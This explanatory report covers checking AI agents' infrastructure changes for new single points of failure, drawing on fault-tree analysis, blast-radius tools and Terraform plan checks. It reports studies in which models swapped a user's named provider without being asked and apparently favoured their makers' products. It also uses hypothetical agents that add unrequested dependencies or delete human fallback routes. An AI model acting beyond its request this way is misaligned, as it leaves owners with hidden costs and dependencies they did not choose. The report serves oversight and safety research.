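# Checking an AI agent's proposed changes for single points of failure

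## Single points of failure and what it means to check a change for them

A single point of failure is a part of a system whose loss alone stops the system from doing its job. Engineers began to search for such parts methodically in the American weapons and space programmes of the mid-twentieth century, and operators of nuclear plants and data centres later did the same. AI agents can also create single points of failure. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, for instance by editing a configuration file or renting a server. Each action changes the system slightly, and the changed system may depend on something it could previously do without.

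Suppose a company's customer support software answers each ticket by sending it to an AI model from vendor A or, if A does not respond, to one from vendor B. Someone asks an agent to tidy up the billing, and the agent puts both vendors behind a gateway, a service that receives every request and forwards it to whichever vendor is available. The software now holds one master key for the gateway instead of a separate access key for each vendor. The agent tests the new route, tickets get answered, and the costs arrive on one bill. Before the change, the company could still answer tickets if one vendor failed. Now, if the gateway crashes or an administrator revokes the master key, no tickets get answered, even if both vendors are working.

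This company is imaginary, but real updates have caused the same kind of problem. *Check before You Change*, by Zhai, Chen and colleagues, cites a Gmail upgrade that made duplicate copies of a service share one vulnerable component, which later made users' data unavailable for many hours. The paper also describes a smaller case, in which an operator keeps copies of a storage database on several servers and a routing change moves one network path from switch Core2 to switch Core1. Every copy still works after the change, but all their traffic now crosses Core1. Neither case involved an AI agent.

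### The terms

The function is what the system must keep doing, which here is answering tickets. An analyst has to define the function first, because the gateway is essential for answering tickets but irrelevant to payroll. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), long the standard American text on failure-mode analysis, requires contractors to define what counts as failure, with performance figures and allowable limits. The ticket company might define failure as "no replies for fifteen minutes".

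A component is anything the function may rely on, including data stores, people and the agent itself. Four kinds matter most here. A model is a particular trained system, such as the version of A's model for which the company wrote its instructions. A may retire that version and keep selling others. A vendor is the firm that sells access to models. If A suspends the company's account, the company loses access to all of A's models at once. A credential is a key, password or certificate, such as the master key, and it can expire while everything it gives access to still works. A service is running software that other software calls, such as the gateway.

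A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops the function. The Department of Defense uses the term "single failure point" and adds the condition that neither redundancy nor an alternative operating procedure makes up for the failure. If staff can answer the tickets by hand while the gateway is down, the gateway is not a single failure point for as long as they can keep up.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces the loss of a function down to component failures. The analyst writes the loss at the top ("tickets go unanswered") and works backwards to its causes, joining them with gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any one of its inputs fails; an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* recommends using OR if an event by itself causes the next event up, and otherwise working out which events are necessary and sufficient and joining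 them with AND. In the ticket company, the failures of vendor A and vendor B meet at an AND gate, while a dead gateway or a revoked master key feeds an OR gate directly below the top. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) warns that a tree covers only the faults its analyst thought realistic, so if nobody thinks of the master key, the tree will omit it and make the system look safer than it is.

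A minimal cut set is a smallest group of components whose joint failure stops the function. PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, the documentation for an engineering program, gives the same definition with "events" instead of components, and cloud researchers call it a minimal risk group. Vendors A and B form one, but the gateway and vendor A do not, because losing the gateway alone stops the tickets. The order of a minimal cut set is the number of components in it, so the two vendors form a set of order two and the gateway a set of order one. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set of order one, and the agent's tidy-up created two of them.

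Failure-mode analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from a failure forward to its effects. It produces a table that lists how each component can fail, what follows, and how serious, likely and detectable that is. One row might record that the master key expires yearly if nobody renews it, that the gateway then refuses all requests and every ticket stops, and that the failure is visible within a minute. The Department of Defense treats the ranking by likelihood as a separate step, criticality analysis, and calls the two together FMECA. Because each row starts from one failure, the table is good at exposing single points of failure but poor at exposing dangerous pairs of failures. PPI's *FMECA for C4ISR Facilities* (2006), a US Army manual, therefore leaves failures that need more than one condition to the fault tree.

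A common-cause failure is one event that disables several components meant to back each other up. For example, if vendors A and B rent space in the same data centre, a power failure there can disable both. Replacement time is how long it takes to restore a component's function with a substitute, and the tolerable outage is the longest loss that the function's owner can accept. A single point of failure is indispensable if its replacement time exceeds the tolerable outage. If the company can tolerate an hour without replies, a gateway that takes a day to rebuild is indispensable, but a master key that takes five minutes to reissue is not, although both are single points of failure.

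### Where the two methods come from

Boeing dates fault tree analysis to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories and says it was first used successfully on the Minuteman missile. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* gives 1961, and EBSCO's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* names H.A. Watson of Bell as the originator. The origin of failure-mode analysis is less certain. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* traces it to a US military procedure of 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), written under a Defense Department contract, credits NASA instead. The foreword of an aerospace standard, reproduced in DSI (2017), dates the first formal methods to the early 1960s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, chooses 1949 but acknowledges that the literature disagrees about both the year and the inventor.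 NASA came to depend on failure-mode analysis partly because an early calculation of Apollo's chances of success came out so low that, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the agency largely gave up numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

Applying these methods to changes is not new. The 1980 standard allows failure-mode analysis of "any major modifications", the Reliability Analysis Center tells engineers to repeat the analysis on any sections they redesign, and Stamatelatos and colleagues list the evaluation of upgrades among the uses of fault trees. These texts were written for hardware projects with scheduled design reviews, and the Department of Defense excludes software from its standard. An agent that edits cloud settings throughout the day is not working on hardware and has no scheduled design reviews.

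### Where a check can stand

In its planning loop, an agent proposes an action, has it checked, carries it out, reads the result and proposes the next one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of such actions and sorts safety checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution.

Suppose the agent's plan has four steps: create the gateway, route vendor A through it, route vendor B through it, and delete the old vendor keys. After the first two steps the company is still safe, because requests can reach B directly. The gateway becomes a single point of failure at the third step, and the fourth deletes the keys the company would need to switch back quickly. A reviewer who sees the whole plan can object before any step runs, but a reviewer who sees one step at a time has to know what the earlier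 steps did, because routing vendor B through the gateway looks much like routing vendor A through it.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes checking each step after the agent calls a tool and before the tool runs. Engineers attach a policy to each tool that specifies which fields the call must contain, whether someone must confirm it, and which facts about the current state must be verified first. The paper estimates that a small team could write these policies in one short burst of work for an agent with a fixed set of infrastructure tools. A search for single points of failure could run at the same stage, but it would need a map of the whole system, while most of these policies need only the details of one call.

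Checking a change after execution is also more useful here than for most safety problems. A new single point of failure causes no outage until the component fails, so the company usually has some time to undo the change, whereas deleting the wrong database does damage immediately.

### What breaks, and what the system can no longer do without

Checking a change for single points of failure means finding out what the system could no longer run without if the change worked as intended. Most tools that grade agents' actions instead estimate blast radius, which is how much harm an action would cause if it went wrong.

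GuardedAct, a system that Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built to vet an LLM's repairs to cloud software, shows how the estimate works. Before a repair reaches the live system, GuardedAct tries it on a simulated copy and follows the effects through the services within three links of the target. The blast radius of an action a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

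where the sum runs over those services, w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulation, 60 simulated seconds by default, that the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses (the 99th percentile) take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. GuardedAct then combines the blast radius with a score r(a) for how easily one can undo that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for rolling back a configuration:

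RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) · (1 − r(a))

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions. If the "rollback confidence" (RC) is at least 0.6, the repair goes ahead automatically; otherwise, a human reviews it.

In 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of injected fault, repairs that an LLM carried out directly degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2% but added about eight seconds per action. It also passed 35% of actions to human operators, who probably contributed to the recoveries. The result comes from one application, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes a complete map of dependencies.

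The formulas can be applied to the gateway move, even though it is outside the five types of action that GuardedAct handles. The new route works, so no service degrades during the simulated minute, and every p is zero, as is the blast radius B. As long as some other candidate has a blast radius above zero, RC is exactly 1 and the change passes at any threshold. Yet the change leaves the company with two single points of failure. The simulation covers only sixty seconds, so it can't show what happens when the master key expires next March.

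A change can also be risky to make but remove a single point of failure. Suppose that at noon on the busiest day of the year, the agent removes the gateway and restores the two direct connections with separate keys. One wrong setting would stop every ticket in progress. If this is the riskiest candidate, and r is the 0.30 that GuardedAct assigns to shifting traffic, then RC is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so a human rightly has to review the change. But if it succeeds, the company can once again lose either vendor or either key and keep answering tickets, so the right response is presumably to make the change at night.

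This check also measures blast radius, but of a different event. If we simulate the gateway failing in the system after the change, B will be large. Both analyses can therefore share one map of dependencies. But someone has to choose to simulate the loss of the gateway, the master key, and every other component that the change touched, whereas GuardedAct simulates only the proposed action.

### What already exists

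Tools for finding shared failures in cloud services are well established. Zhai and colleagues describe three, INDaaS, reCloud and RepAudit, which find a service's risk groups before it goes live. The tools use a fault graph, which is the paper's name for a fault tree drawn from the service's dependencies. CloudCanary, the system Zhai and colleagues built, repeats the audit at each update. All four tools are for human operators, and none of their results comes from changes that an AI agent proposed.

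The closest related work on AI agents is *OpenKedge* (2026), which compares an agent's proposed cloud change with a live record of how the company's resources connect. In one simulated test, an agent asked to shut down a server that it believed was unused, and OpenKedge blocked the request because other resources still depended on the server. This check protects resources that already rely on what the agent tries to remove. Nobody was about to lose anything in the gateway move, so a check of this kind would have no obvious reason to stop it.

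*InfraBench* (2026) evaluates infrastructure agents partly by the state they leave behind. Across 18 configurations, agents often restored a function but left later obligations unresolved. This is some reason to expect agents to overlook dependencies too, although the benchmark's planned test, in which an agent must redesign a system after an incident, is not yet built.

As of October 2026, two searches of the preprint server arXiv had found no published tool that takes an agent's proposed action, works out what system would result and searches that system for single points of failure. This is weak evidence that none exists, especially since most commercial products would not appear on arXiv.

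Several papers use similar terms but study different problems. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends classical risk analysis to changes that an organisation makes to its agent, such as swapping in a new model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tracks risk through a dependency graph of 17 simulated agents after one of them fails, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one agent's mistake grows as others build on it. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) uses fault trees, but to test how well LLMs trace malfunctions in conversation with a user. In a small number of cases the models misread the tree's structure, which the paper attributes partly to occasional errors in reasoning about its gates. Anyone who builds the missing system would do well to have ordinary software evaluate the gates.

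## Dependencies that AI agents introduce unprompted

The ticket company's agent added a dependency nobody had asked for. It is hard to say how often real agents do this, because researchers have mostly studied an easier question: which vendors' products a model writes into code when the request doesn't specify one.

### How concentrated the choices are

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven LLMs, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write Python programs for 30 kinds of job, such as recognising speech or sending marketing email. The prompts asked for code that uses open-source services but named no provider. From 20,026 responses, the researchers counted how often each model used each provider, and summarised the counts for each job with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

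G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers in the responses for that job, and xᵢ is the number of responses that used provider i, with providers ranked from least to most used. G is 0 if a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if it uses one provider almost exclusively. The median G was 0.80. The most extreme case was speech recognition, where 98.6% of the responses from DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google.

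A median G of 0.80 is high, but the same value can result from quite different patterns of use. With ten providers, G is 0.80 if a model uses one in 90% of its programs and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. G is also 0.80 if the model uses two providers equally and never uses the other eight.

The index also measures concentration across separate programs. Suppose a model writes a thousand speech programs, each with one speech provider. Every program stops if its provider fails, whether the model chose Google every time or spread its choices over ten firms. The owner of a single program therefore learns almost nothing from the index, though concentration matters for the industry because one outage could stop many companies at once.

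Popularity explains only part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the models' cloud-hosting code, Amazon's share was above 30%, but Azure's was only 2%.

### Whether models pick their makers' products

If one company both makes the agent and hosts the software that the agent writes, a single suspended account could take away both the software and the agent that might have repaired it. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built the VIBench benchmark to test whether models lean towards this arrangement. It has 20 programming jobs, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, for which several cloud companies sell comparable services. Ten of the 13 models tested had ties to a company that sells such services: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or OpenAI. The researchers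 group OpenAI with Microsoft because Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, sells OpenAI's models. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls.

Any model may use Google often simply because Google's service is popular or suits the job, so the researchers subtract the controls' rate from the model's own. As an agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 71.4% of the main files it wrote. The three controls averaged 32.2%, an excess of 39.2 percentage points for Gemini.

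The excess was smaller when models answered in a single reply without tools. It was 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant positive excess in single replies. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google slightly less than the controls did (−4.5 points), and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon much less (−13.8 points). Seven of the ten models could also run as agents, and all seven had a positive excess when they did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Catal and colleagues make no claim about the cause and warn against inferring intent from the numbers.

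### Whether later files follow the first

Each model worked as an agent and had to build a folder of ten files. Four core files do the main work, two helper files hold shared settings, and four later files do other work that any provider could handle, whichever one the core files use. In the messaging task, for example, the core files publish and read messages, while the later files summarise results, screen text for unsafe content, translate it and store records. Each model did every task ten times, five times with a list of suitable services in the prompt.

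The researchers first checked whether the first core file used the maker's products. In runs where it did, they measured persistence, the maker's share of the four later files. A file that used two providers counted as half for each.

| Model | Excess over controls, core files (points) | First file uses maker's products | Persistence in later files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.2 | 75.6% (149 of 197 runs) | 90.3% |
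| Nova Pro | 30.8 | 56.5% (109 of 193) | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.2 | 40.9% (81 of 198) | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3 | 52.3% (102 of 195) | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.9 | 27.3% (54 of 198) | 58.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3 | 4.5% (9 of 198) | 77.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 2.4 | 4.3% (7 of 162) | 14.3% |

Alibaba's Qwen and IBM's Granite showed little effect. They rarely began with their makers' products, so their persistence figures are based on nine and seven runs, respectively. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different agent software, the excess in core files nearly disappeared for both (−0.9 and 0.2 points), while Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess stayed at 37.2 points.

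High persistence could mean that the first choice influences later ones, or that the model would have used its own maker, such as Google, in every file anyway. Distinguishing the two requires the maker's share of later files in runs where the first file used another provider, which Catal and colleagues do not report. The maker's share of core files is a rough substitute. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is 48.5%, close to its persistence of 51.2%, so there is little sign that the first choice influences later ones. For GPT-5.4 Mini the gap is much larger, 38.1% against 79.3%, but it may have another explanation. Most of the later files summarise, translate, screen or index text, and OpenAI is an obvious supplier for such work whatever the first file uses.

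The prompt also lists all ten files at the start, so a model can plan to use one provider for all of them. Many engineers would choose a single provider too, to have one account and one bill.

Operators can easily change these leanings, whatever their cause. When the prompt listed suitable services, a group of affiliated models used their makers' products in 67.3% of core files if the maker was listed first and 30.2% if it was listed last. When the list omitted the maker, the rate fell to 0.7%, even though the prompt still allowed other providers. If a company gave its agent a list of approved vendors, the agent would probably make most of its choices from that list.

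### When the code already uses another provider

VIBench starts from an empty folder, but the ticket company already had a working system. Zhang and colleagues come closer to that situation in a second experiment. They gave models code that already used a particular provider and asked for help with something else, such as finding a bug or adding a test. The model replaced the provider without being asked in 11,582 of 571,057 responses (2.0%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. The most replacements occurred when models were translating code into another programming language or debugging. When adding tests or new functions, they replaced the provider in only 0.3% of responses.

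The study grew out of one such case. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service. The program then needed an account with a vendor, and the researcher's organisation had no budget for the service.

An agent may edit the same system many times, which raises the chance of at least one replacement. If each edit independently carried a 2% chance, the chance over fifty edits would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. At 0.3% per edit, it would be 14%. The true figure for a current agent could be well outside this range, since the models in the study are old and an agent's edits to one system are not independent. People may also miss the replacements. In a small test, 87% of participants did not notice them directly and accepted the code.

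Explicitly telling the model to keep the named service cut the average replacement rate from about 30% to 10% on a smaller set of prompts deliberately filled with cases that trigger replacements. General appeals to be fair and objective raised the rate.

### What coding agents choose

Both academic studies gave models artificial programming jobs. Amplifying, a research firm, asks commercial coding agents ordinary developers' questions inside small sample projects. The firm sells benchmarking to vendors who want agents to choose their tools and offers reports to investors, so it has an interest in showing that agents' choices affect markets. But it describes its methods in some detail.

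In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, 100 questions that named no tools, such as "how do i deploy this?" They used three Claude models and four projects, and repeated each question three times. Of 2,430 responses, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice of tool. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code, accounted for 94% of the choices in its category, and the payment company Stripe accounted for 91% of those in its own. Claude Code chose Vercel to host every JavaScript project. Its choices did depend on the project, though, and it usually chose Railway to host the Python one.

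None of these winners belonged to Anthropic. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), which compares Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent across 12 categories and five projects, does show a link between an agent's recommendations and its maker's acquisitions. Codex recommended Statsig, a company OpenAI had bought, in 27% of its answers about feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Claude Code never made Statsig its first choice. Claude Code recommended Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of the relevant answers, against 13% for Codex. Amplifying warns that these gaps are only correlations. Claude Code might have recommended Bun just as often before the purchase, and the Bun figures rest on 30 answers per agent.

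Later surveys found mixed evidence that models favor their own maker's products. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, collected 1,860 answers from two Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 5. Asked in English which LLM to build on, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, most often recommended Claude, a competitor's product. The three models mostly agreed in English, but the answers changed when the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese. In October 2026, Amplifying reported that OpenAI's agent Dots builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default. That platform runs on Cloudflare, so these apps depend on both companies. Meta's agent Muse, given the same request, built its apps on a local machine and struggled to make them public.

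### Code the agent writes itself

Agents sometimes write their own solution instead of adding a vendor. In Ong and Vikati's first survey, Claude Code did this in at least some answers in 12 of the 20 categories. However, custom code made up only 252 of the 2,073 choices, or 12%, and was the top choice in just three categories: feature flags, authentication and real-time updates. Ong claims in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that it was the top choice in all 12, but the survey's figures contradict this.

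When Amplifying repeated the questions for *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of choices, up from 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5. VIBench could not have detected this tendency, because its prompt requires an outside provider in every core and later file.

Custom code also introduces dependencies. For example, to store recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again, Sonnet 4.5 usually installed Redis, a separate cache server. Fable 5 more often wrote a small cache inside the program, which avoids depending on a separate server. But that cache empties whenever the program restarts, and if the company runs a second copy of the program as a backup, that copy has its own cache, which may hold older data.

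Login code raises a more serious problem. In the first survey, Claude Code responded to every authentication question for the Python project by writing its own code to issue signed tokens to users. A company that uses this code needs no login vendor, but every login depends on the signing key and on open-source cryptography libraries. The company also needs somebody who understands the code. If only the agent can repair it, the login function also depends on the agent. The surveys did not test whether a company's staff could maintain the code the agents wrote.

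Some custom code only delays adding a vendor. In 53 of Fable's 163 custom solutions, a vendor is listed as the later replacement, and for all 16 of its caches that vendor is Redis. In one answer, Fable's stated reason for writing its own login code was that the vendor, Supabase, needs an account and keys "only you can create". An agent that already holds a company's cloud credentials doesn't have that obstacle, and the easiest service for it to add is probably another one from the same cloud. If so, the surveys understate how readily an infrastructure agent would add a vendor.

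### From a favoured vendor to a single point of failure

An agent that keeps choosing the same vendor can reduce the number of single points of failure. Suppose every reply at the ticket company must pass through five steps, such as translating the ticket, screening it and saving a record. Using a different vendor for each step creates five single points of failure, while using Google for all of them creates only one.

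If each vendor is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, outages at five vendors stop the tickets about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. One vendor whose services all fail together stops them for about nine hours. In practice, a vendor's services also fail one at a time, so the real advantage of using one vendor is smaller. Still, the persistence that Catal and colleagues measured may well reduce the number of vendors whose failure alone can stop a function.

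An agent's preference for one vendor does harm when that vendor also supplies the backup. If a company uses a Google translation service and asks for a second in case the first fails, and the agent adds another from Google, the suspension of one Google account can disable both. VIBench does not cover this case, because its later files do different jobs from the core files and none is a backup for another. Relying on one vendor for several functions also means that a single suspension might stop both tickets and payroll.

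The common choice may also be the best one. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether agents pick a tool because it is good or because it appears often in training data. A popular tool tends to have better documentation and more people who can fix it, and some popular tools have several suppliers. Claude Code chose PostgreSQL more often than any other database, and PostgreSQL is open source and hosted by many companies. Fable named no host in 40% of its database answers. A company whose agent always picks PostgreSQL can change hosts more easily than one whose agent picks a database that only Google sells.

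Not every vendor that agents favour matters to the function. If GitHub Actions fails, the ticket company cannot release updates in the usual way, but customers still get their replies.

To decide whether an agent's choice has created a single point of failure, then, one needs facts that a count of vendors leaves out:

- which function is at stake, and whether it uses the vendor while running or only when somebody changes the software;
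- whether another route can do the same job, and whether it shares an account, a key or a supplier with the first;
- which routes existed before the change, and whether the agent removed any of them.

Whether the company could live with the loss depends further on how quickly it could switch to a substitute.

To test this directly, researchers could give an agent a working system with a known backup, ask it to do an unrelated chore, and list the minimal cut sets before and after. Repeating the chore with human engineers would show whether agents do any worse. Zhang and colleagues had original code to compare against, but it was a single piece, too small to show whether the rest of the system offered another route. The ticket company's gateway would have looked harmless in their data because the code still used vendors A and B.

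## Describing the system before and after a proposed action

To find the single points of failure that an agent's change would create, an analyst needs to compare two dependency models, one of the current system and one of the system after the change. A dependency model lists components and records which of them rely on which. A model of the later system alone would show that the ticket company cannot answer tickets without its support software, but not that this was already true before the change.

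### Building the two models

For the gateway move, the work has five steps:

1. Name the function and what counts as losing it, such as fifteen minutes without replies.
2. List the components the function relies on: the support software, vendors A and B, and an access key for each vendor.
3. Record which components are all required and which are alternatives. The software needs a vendor and that vendor's key, but either pair will do.
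4. Copy the model and apply the change to the copy. Here the analyst adds the gateway and the master key, routes both vendors through the gateway, and deletes the old keys.
5. Keep both versions. If the company accepts the change, the new version becomes the starting point for the agent's next action.

The two models then look like this:

Before: tickets = support software AND ((vendor A AND key A) OR (vendor B AND key B))

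After: tickets = support software AND gateway AND master key AND (vendor A OR vendor B)

These lines describe what has to work, whereas a fault tree describes what has to fail. An analyst converting the lines into a fault tree therefore swaps AND and OR, so that required components feed an OR gate and alternatives feed an AND gate. Ordinary software can then search the before and after versions for components whose failure alone would cause the system to fail.

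### How much an action reveals in advance

The fourth step is easy only if the analyst knows what the action will do. Some actions come with a detailed description of their effects, and others with none.

| Action | What an analyst can read beforehand | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform or OpenTofu plan | Resources to create, change or delete, and references between them | Which resources are alternatives; anything managed elsewhere |
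| Permissions file | Which user or program may act on which resource | Whether the program ever uses the permission |
| Package manifest | Names and versions of software libraries | Outside services that the libraries call |
| Shell command | The text of the command | Often, most of its effects |
| Signed subscription | Perhaps only a contract | The vendor's own suppliers, the account that pays |

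Permissions can help show where to look for credentials. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026) describes a free tool that analyzes a program's source code to work out which permissions the program needs. Since August 2026, the tool can also work out the permissions needed to deploy a Terraform plan. The program uses the first set while it runs, whereas the company needs the second set to change the system, which it may have to do only during a repair.

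Package lists look more complete than they are. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports a 2023 study that tested six dependency-listing tools on 26 Java projects and found that they could produce different lists for the same project.

A shell command may download a script and run it, so reading the command reveals little about its effects. The agent can run it on a disposable copy of the system, and the analyst can compare the copy before and after. Nobody can test a subscription this way. The company could require the agent to state the vendor, the paying account and the renewal date before subscribing, but somebody would still have to check those details.

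### From a plan to edges

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, lets engineers describe servers, keys and other resources in configuration files. It compares the files with the existing resources, writes a plan of the changes it would make, and carries out the plan in a separate stage called "apply". OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot, works the same way.

Both programs can export a plan as structured text. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the export contains the state before the change, the planned values afterwards, a list of changes to resources, and the new configuration. This shortened extract describes the gateway move, with invented resource names:

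```
"resource_changes": [
  {"address": "gateway.main",     "change": {"actions": ["create"]}},
  {"address": "access_key.master","change": {"actions": ["create"]}},
  {"address": "app.support",      "change": {"actions": ["update"]}},
  {"address": "access_key.a",     "change": {"actions": ["delete"]}},
  {"address": "access_key.b",     "change": {"actions": ["delete"]}}
],
"configuration": {"root_module": {"resources": [
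  {"address": "app.support", "expressions": {
    "model_url": {"references": ["gateway.main"]},
    "api_key":   {"references": ["access_key.master"]},
    "log_level": {"constant_value": "info"}}}
]}}
```

The list of changes shows which components to add to the copy and which to remove. Each reference becomes an edge, a link from one component to another that it relies on. The extract yields two edges because the support software needs both the gateway and the master key. The logging level yields no edge because it is a fixed value.

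A program that reads only references will miss some edges. If the agent had typed the gateway's web address as plain text, the export would contain it as a constant, with no link to the gateway. HashiCorp also warns that the export omits expressions in "dynamic blocks", which generate repeated settings.

The configuration in the export is the new one, so an analyst needs another source for the old edges, such as the saved model or the earlier configuration files. OpenTofu's *JSON Output Format* also documents a list of dependencies for each resource in the stored state, which could supply some of these edges.

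References also don't show whether a component is required or has an alternative. The old configuration referred to both vendor keys, but the rule that either key was enough was in the support software's code. A program that treated every reference as a requirement would count two single points of failure before the change (the two vendor keys) and two after it (a gateway and a key), and conclude that the change had made no difference. To get the gates right, someone has to read the code that switches between vendors or, better, block vendor A in a test and see whether replies continue.

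### Checks between plan and apply

The pause between plan and apply is a natural place for a check, and companies already sell tools that use it.

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, tests each plan against rules that the customer has written as code. In HashiCorp's account of how to govern AI agents, failing a mandatory rule stops the run, while failing an advisory rule only produces a warning. An agent without special permissions cannot override a mandatory rule. Customers can also attach an outside program to check the run. According to HashiCorp's *Run tasks*, the service sends details of the run to the program and waits for a pass or a fail. If this check is mandatory, a timeout also stops the run.

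These controls check whatever the customer chooses, typically security, compliance and the use of approved building blocks. HashiCorp doesn't describe a rule that checks for new single points of failure, but a company could attach one as a run task after the plan. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* reports that a competitor, Pulumi, also lets its agent preview changes, apply coded rules and request human review.

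HashiCorp also recommends giving each agent its own workspace, a group of resources with a separate state and separate permissions. This limits the damage an agent can do but probably also reduces what the plan covers. If payroll software in another workspace sends requests to the gateway, a plan for the gateway's workspace might not include payroll. The company would have to combine models from several workspaces to see that dependency.

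Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, has a product closer to the check an analyst would want. Harness' *IaCM Blast Radius Agent* describes a step that runs right after a Terraform or OpenTofu plan and draws a graph of the resources. A reviewer can follow the graph up to three links from any resource, in either direction. The tool combines the graph analysis with an LLM's reasoning to score the whole plan's risk from 1 to 10, where 7 or more is high. A company can require approval for plans above a score it chooses.

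Harness gives no formula for the score and no figures on its accuracy. Because the score concerns blast radius, a plan to add the gateway and a plan to remove it might score equally high. The reviewer would still have to work out which one leaves the company more exposed. The graph is probably more useful for this purpose, if someone adds the alternatives and the components that Terraform does not manage.

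### What automatic inventories leave out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. Governments have begun to extend it to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends that the list name each model, its version, its producer and any earlier model it derives from, along with the interfaces of outside services that the system uses. Such a list would be a good start for the ticket company because it would identify vendors' models and perhaps the gateway.

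A software bill of materials (SBOM) may not name the vendor that sells a service. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, joint guidance led by the American cybersecurity agency, replaces the field for a component's supplier with one for its producer, because "supplier" was ambiguous when distributors were involved. A company that buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft might therefore list only OpenAI, even though Microsoft could also cut off its access. The gateway's operator may also have suppliers that no customer can see.

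The guidance has no field for the payment account. Before the gateway move, each vendor billed the company separately. After the move, the costs arrive on one bill, so if the bank declines that payment, the company may lose both vendors at once. The account therefore belongs in the "after" model as a required component, even though it appears nowhere in the support software's code.

There is also no field for credentials, including the one that can reset the others. Suppose an administrator can reissue the master key in five minutes, but must first log in to the gateway through an email account that belonged to a former employee. Losing that account would not stop any tickets, but it would prevent the company from replacing the master key, so the analyst should record the account as something the repair depends on.

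People and what they know are missing too. One person may be the only one who remembers how to answer tickets by hand or whom to call at vendor B. The agent also belongs in the model if the function depends on its continuing work, but not if it only built the gateway. For example, if the agent renews the master key every month, answering tickets depends on the agent, the AI model it runs on and the account that pays for that AI model.

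An analyst can identify most of these components from invoices, contracts and lists of administrators, and much of the rest from interviews. An analyst who starts from software alone has no obvious reason to check these sources.

### When an agent retires the manual procedure

Leaving people out of the description matters most when an agent automates their work. Suppose the ticket company also issues refunds. Two clerks do this by logging in to a payment company's website with a shared password and following a short written guide. The ticket company asks an agent to take over. The agent starts issuing refunds with its own key. After a week without problems, it deletes the clerks' login and archives the guide. The clerks move to other jobs.

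This change has a useful intermediate stage, so it needs three models:

Before: refunds = payment company AND clerks' login AND guide AND (clerk 1 OR clerk 2)

Both routes: refunds = payment company AND ((clerks' login AND guide AND (clerk 1 OR clerk 2)) OR (agent AND agent's model AND agent's key))

After: refunds = payment company AND agent AND agent's model AND agent's key

During the quiet week, the payment company is the only single point of failure, because the clerks can take over if the agent fails and the agent can carry on without the clerks. The automation has made refunds safer. The clean-up then removes the clerks' route, which makes the agent, its model and its key single points of failure.

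A comparison that covered only software would show a new program and key being added and, later, an unused login being deleted. Many security reviewers would welcome that deletion. The comparison would leave out the clerks and their guide, so reviewers could not tell from it that the login was part of a fallback.

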